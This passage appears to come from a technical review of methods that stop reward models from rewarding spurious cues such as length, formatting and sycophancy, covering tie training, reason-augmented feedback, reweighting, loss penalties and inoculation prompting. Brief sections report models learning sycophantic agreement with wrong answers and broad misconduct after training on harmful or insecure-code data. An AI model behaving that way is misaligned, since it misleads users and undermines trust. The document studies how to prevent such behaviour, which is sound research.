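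Moya and colleagues prove a more general result within the same approximation, under a further technical condition. For any number of cues, the cues' typical combined contribution to the score gap is no larger with ties than without them. If there is only one cue, ties also can't increase the change in margin caused by a given shift in that cue.

They tested the method on the hotel comparisons described earlier, with ties making up 30% of the training pairs. In the main version, the two hotels were almost equally good, but one had the best possible irrelevant attributes and the other the worst. In a control version, the irrelevant attributes still followed the small difference in quality.

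| Training data | Attributes match quality | Attributes unrelated to quality | Attributes reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Control ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Ties with opposite attributes | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The control ties produced more than half of the improvement on reversed attributes, so much of the benefit did not require a strong contrast in the cue. The best model was still influenced by the irrelevant attributes, since its accuracy differed across the three columns. In a separate series of runs, increasing the share of ties from zero to 10% raised accuracy on reversed attributes by 11.4 points, and increasing it further to 50% added another 10.9.

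The main difficulty is finding ties. If engineers know the cue, they can edit it directly. If they only suspect several cues, they can vary each one without changing the content. If they don't know what the cue might be, they can build ties from answers to other prompts, as RRM does. Moya and colleagues consider finding ties automatically at scale an open problem. Engineers also have to decide what counts as equal quality. On the Bradley-Terry reading, dataset A's annotators preferred longer answers, so treating answers of different lengths as ties would override that preference.

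### Asking for the reason behind a preference

Annotators can supply some of the information that preference labels leave out. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) attach a short reason to each preference between two robot movements. In their example, a person prefers a robot arm that picks up a large red box to one that picks up a small blue box. If the large box is always red, the labels can't show whether size or colour mattered, but the person can say "because it picks up the large box".

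Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a frozen language model to turn the task description and the reason into lists of numbers, θ and ψ. A trainable encoder turns each movement into another list, φ, and the reward is the product φ·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

φ_reason = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

The reward splits in the same way. One loss term applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the reason part alone, so that this part has to account for the preference. A strict version pushes the remainder to be equal for the two movements. A looser version, better suited to preferences with many plausible reasons, requires only that the reason part differ more between the movements than the remainder does. Another term limits the reason part's share of the reward, so that the model doesn't assign the whole reward to it.

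Hwang and colleagues report that ReCouPLe's reward accuracy under distribution shift was up to 1.5 times that of the methods they compared it with, and that the resulting policies performed up to twice as well on new tasks. The actual accuracies can't be worked out from the ratio alone, since 1.5 times could mean 75% against 50% or 45% against 30%.

Even with the projection, the encoder could record colour along the direction for "large" and still satisfy the loss if the box is red in every comparison whose stated reason is size. Ruling this out would require other comparisons in which size and colour vary separately, perhaps from tasks that share the same reasons.

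The experiments used robot movements, and the reasons people give for preferring one chatbot answer to another may be less reliable. For example, someone who likes long answers may sincerely say that the longer one was "more thorough".

### Giving less weight to fragile preferences

Engineers can also keep the same pairs and change how much the model learns from each. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) first applies simple rules to each preferred answer to make versions with, for example, less formatting or plainer wording. The reward model scores these versions during training but isn't trained on them. The scores show how much it currently relies on the features that the rules remove or reduce.

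Let m be the score gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, and m′ the gap after an edit. The pair's sensitivity is the average of |m − m′|, plus a penalty that depends on how often an edit reverses the ranking. Its weight in the loss is then

w = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

If removing the headings lowers the gap from 1.2 to 0.9, the pair keeps a weight of 0.7. If the gap goes from 0.5 to −0.2, the change is 0.7 and the reversal adds a penalty, so the weight is below 0.3.

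On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, this raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 41.3% to 50.0% and that of an 8-billion-parameter model from 49.8% to 54.4%. Accuracy also rose when the styles matched, by 3.8 and 1.4 points, so the models had become somewhat better at recognising correct answers as well as less sensitive to style. Style still mattered a great deal, since the gap between easy and hard scores fell only from 50 to 41 points in the smaller model and from 40.5 to 36 in the larger one.

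The weights have to be updated as the model changes. When they were calculated only once, before training, accuracy on the hard comparisons fell to 38.5%, lower than with no weights. An untrained model has not yet learned the shortcuts that the weights are meant to correct.

The method edits only preferred answers, so formatting can reduce a pair's weight only when the formatted answer won. As with the selection effect described earlier, this could create a preference that no annotator had, in this case for plain answers. The RM-Bench results show no sign that this went too far, since both models still did much better when the correct answer had the more elaborate style.

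### Penalising the cue in the loss

If engineers can measure a cue, they can penalise the reward model for following it. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) do this for several cues at once in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*. They count characters to measure length, use the share of distinct words to measure vocabulary, and have GPT-4o rate features such as sycophancy from 0 to 10.

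Each cue has a *kernel*, a similarity measure that equals 1 when two answers have the same amount of the cue and approaches 0 as the amounts diverge. K is a weighted average of these kernels, and the loss for each pair is

−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) − λ₁K)

When the two answers have similar cues, K is close to 1, so the model must produce a slightly larger score gap to reach the same loss. This makes it learn more from pairs where the cues can't explain the preference. A second term, multiplied by λ₂, penalises the squared correlation between the reward and each cue within a batch of answers. Both multipliers stayed at or below 0.1. At that size, the first term can increase a pair's error signal by at most about 11%, so the correlation penalty may have had the larger effect.

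On RewardBench, the method scored 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model also based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. On RM-Bench, it had the highest average of the models tested, 71.0%, but it scored only 46.9% on the hard comparisons, below several of the other models. Ye and colleagues point out that those models were trained on different data.

They also report that the reward's correlations with length, tone and sycophancy on RM-Bench were close to zero. Those correlations are hard to reconcile with the model's easy score of 90.6%, which is almost 44 points above its hard score. The model may have been responding to Markdown formatting, which is not among the cues they describe. Pooling answers to different prompts can also hide a preference that exists among answers to the same prompt.

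A correlation of zero is the wrong target if the cue accompanies real quality. Suppose quality q and length ℓ each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. A perfect reward model, r = q, has a correlation of 0.5 with length and would be penalized. Adjusting for length to bring the correlation to zero would change the model to r = q − 0.5ℓ, which gives a lower reward to the longer of two equally good answers. Ye and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate helpfulness as one of the features, and removing the reward's correlation with helpfulness would defeat the purpose of the reward model.

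Tie training can also discard useful information. In the earlier example, where the model used length as a proxy for completeness, ties between concise and padded answers would push length's weight towards zero, leaving the model with no information about completeness. Whether this improves the model depends on whether the long answers it sees in deployment are more complete or just padded.

### Rewarding answers that fit the prompt

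Lu and colleagues' own method avoids naming cues by measuring how closely an answer relates to its prompt. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from a sparse-autoencoder representation of the answer. Each prompt in the decoder's training data comes with four answers by different writers. The answers share the prompt's subject but differ in style, so the decoder should learn to ignore style. If e is the reconstruction error, the reward model's loss for each pair becomes

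−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) + k(e⁺ − e⁻))

When the preferred answer has the lower reconstruction error, e⁺ − e⁻ is negative, so the model has to produce a larger score gap. According to the derivation, the result is the ordinary reward minus k times the reconstruction error.

In 300 comparisons between a preferred answer and a longer or more sycophantic rewrite of it, the decoder gave the original the lower error 87.7% of the time. Between preferred and rejected answers, it picked the preferred one only 48.7% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Training on more answers per prompt helped more than training on more prompts. This decoder was trained on 20,000 prompts with four answers each, while one trained on 80,000 prompts with one answer each scored 83.3% on the rewrites.

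Adding the decoder's signal raised the 9-billion-parameter reward model's RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. Another test used double rewriting to compare longer and shorter versions of the same answers. The ordinary model was right in 24.6% of these comparisons, apparently because it preferred the shorter version, while the new model was right in 48.0%, close to indifference. The effect on the answers it selected was small. When each reward model chose the best of eight answers, the new model's length-adjusted win rate was 49.9%, compared with 48.3% for the ordinary model. The unadjusted rate was 41.0% for both, and the new model's chosen answers were 3% shorter.

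An answer can be relevant to the prompt and still be wrong or harmful. A refusal to help build a weapon may look less relevant than instructions for building one, and Lu and colleagues had to switch off the signal for the most extreme pairs. Accuracy on safety questions still fell slightly, from 89.7% to 88.2%. Their theory also assumes that cues are independent of the prompt. General flattery may be, but an answer that repeats the user's opinion is not, and could even make the prompt easier to reconstruct.

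### Working on the representation

Last-layer retraining, described earlier, refits only the final layer, using data in which the cue does not predict the label. It suits reward models because their final layer is usually a weighted sum of the language model's activations. Refitting this layer is the same logistic regression on feature differences used in the DPO analysis. A reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama has only about 4,000 weights in its final layer, so refitting them should require far fewer balanced pairs than full training.

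The method requires engineers to know the cue well enough to assemble those pairs. Moya and colleagues note that remedies developed for classifiers, including this one, often depend on such knowledge. The method also fails if the frozen layers lack the intended feature, as may have happened in the one-pixel network and the CoinRun agent. Even if the feature was originally present, earlier training can merge it with the cue. If the frozen layers output only the sum of correctness and length, no choice of final weights can separate the two. For a reward model, engineers could instead fit a final layer to the language model as it was before preference training.

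Engineers can also remove the model's internal feature for the cue during fine-tuning. At every training step, they set the feature to zero or remove the direction that carries it, so the model has to fit the data using what remains. This prevents later layers from coming to rely on the feature, whereas removing it from a finished model takes away something they already rely on. Removing the feature during training can also stop the cue from causing gradient starvation.

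Duplicate features are a bigger problem during training than in a finished model. If a second feature also records length, a finished model might not use it, but gradient descent will train the model to use it whenever doing so lowers the loss. Engineers also have to identify the right feature, which is no easier during training than in a finished model.

### Naming the cue in the training prompt

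*Inoculation prompting* keeps the flawed examples but changes their instructions. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to each training prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when they use the model. If a model already behaves that way when told to, training on these examples puts little pressure on it to change how it behaves without the instruction. For example, if the instruction raises the probability of the flawed response from 0.3 to 0.9, the error that training has to correct shrinks from 0.7 to 0.1.

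In one experiment, they trained Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. The training data contained a spurious cue, in that reviews mentioning ambience always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had a rating of 0 to 2. The inoculation prompts told the model to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambience. When the pattern was reversed at test time, the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the cue. Even the worst prompt did much better than ordinary training with a corrective instruction added only at test time.

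The prompt has to name the right cue. Prompts about food or shoe size were much less effective than prompts about ambience. In another experiment, the training data contained praise for the user and agreement with the user's arithmetic solutions, which were always correct. Prompts that asked for praise reduced the praise, but most did not reduce the model's tendency to agree with wrong solutions.

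Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt that, before training, most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour. In the sentiment task, that strength correlated at 0.90 with how well the prompt worked. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other tests. The approach failed for a base model that did not follow the instructions.

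Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), subtitled "Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time", applied the method to emergent misalignment. Telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant while training it on three narrow harmful datasets almost completely prevented broad misconduct, though the model still learned the narrow behaviour. A general description of the unwanted trait can therefore work even if it doesn't mention the details of the data.

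The side effects of inoculation prompting appear modest but not negligible. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they used inoculation prompts on data without the unwanted behaviour, although training on Reddit replies in this way made a model worse at following instructions. The unwanted behaviour may also return when a later prompt resembles the one used in training, as it sometimes did in Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code for teaching. Wichers and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so their results may not apply to reinforcement learning, where the inoculation prompt would also change which responses the model produces and learns from.

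### When another cue takes over

Suppressing one cue can increase a model's reliance on another. Suppose preferred answers exceed rejected ones by an average of 0.3 in both length and formatting. The average squared difference is 1 for each cue, and the average product of the two differences is 0.5. Without ties, each cue gets a weight of 0.4. If engineers add many ties that differ only in length, the weight on length approaches zero, but the weight on formatting rises to 0.6 because the model now uses formatting to fit preferences that length had helped to fit. This is consistent with Moya and colleagues' theorem, which limits only the combined contribution of the cues. Ties in which length and formatting vary independently would reduce both weights.

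The same thing might have happened in the model trained by Ye and colleagues, if formatting explains its 44-point gap. To find out, they would have to measure the model's response to formatting before and after penalising the other cues. Tests of a remedy should therefore include cues that the remedy does not target. RM-Bench is a weak test of this kind for DynaCF, because DynaCF's edits change both length and formatting.

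### Remedies and more varied data

Collecting more varied data is the simplest alternative to a special method. It greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun, although in other maze experiments minimax-regret training sometimes worked with fewer varied levels. In the restaurant experiment, inoculation recovered most of the accuracy lost to the cue, but training on data without the cue still worked better.

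Ties and counterfactual pairs also add variety to the training data, so a fair comparison would add the same number of ordinary pairs in which the cue varies independently of quality. In the hotel experiment, these pairs would have shuffled irrelevant attributes and correct labels, and they could also teach the model more about price and distance. Moya and colleagues leave comparisons with other remedies to future work.

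Most comparisons between methods come from the developers of one of them. Lu and colleagues' method scored higher than their version of RRM in the larger model (86.8% to 85.9%) but lower in the smaller one (74.5% to 75.5%). The choice of base model can matter as much as the remedy. With ordinary training, moving from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 8-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons by 8.5 points, almost exactly as much as DynaCF added to the smaller model.
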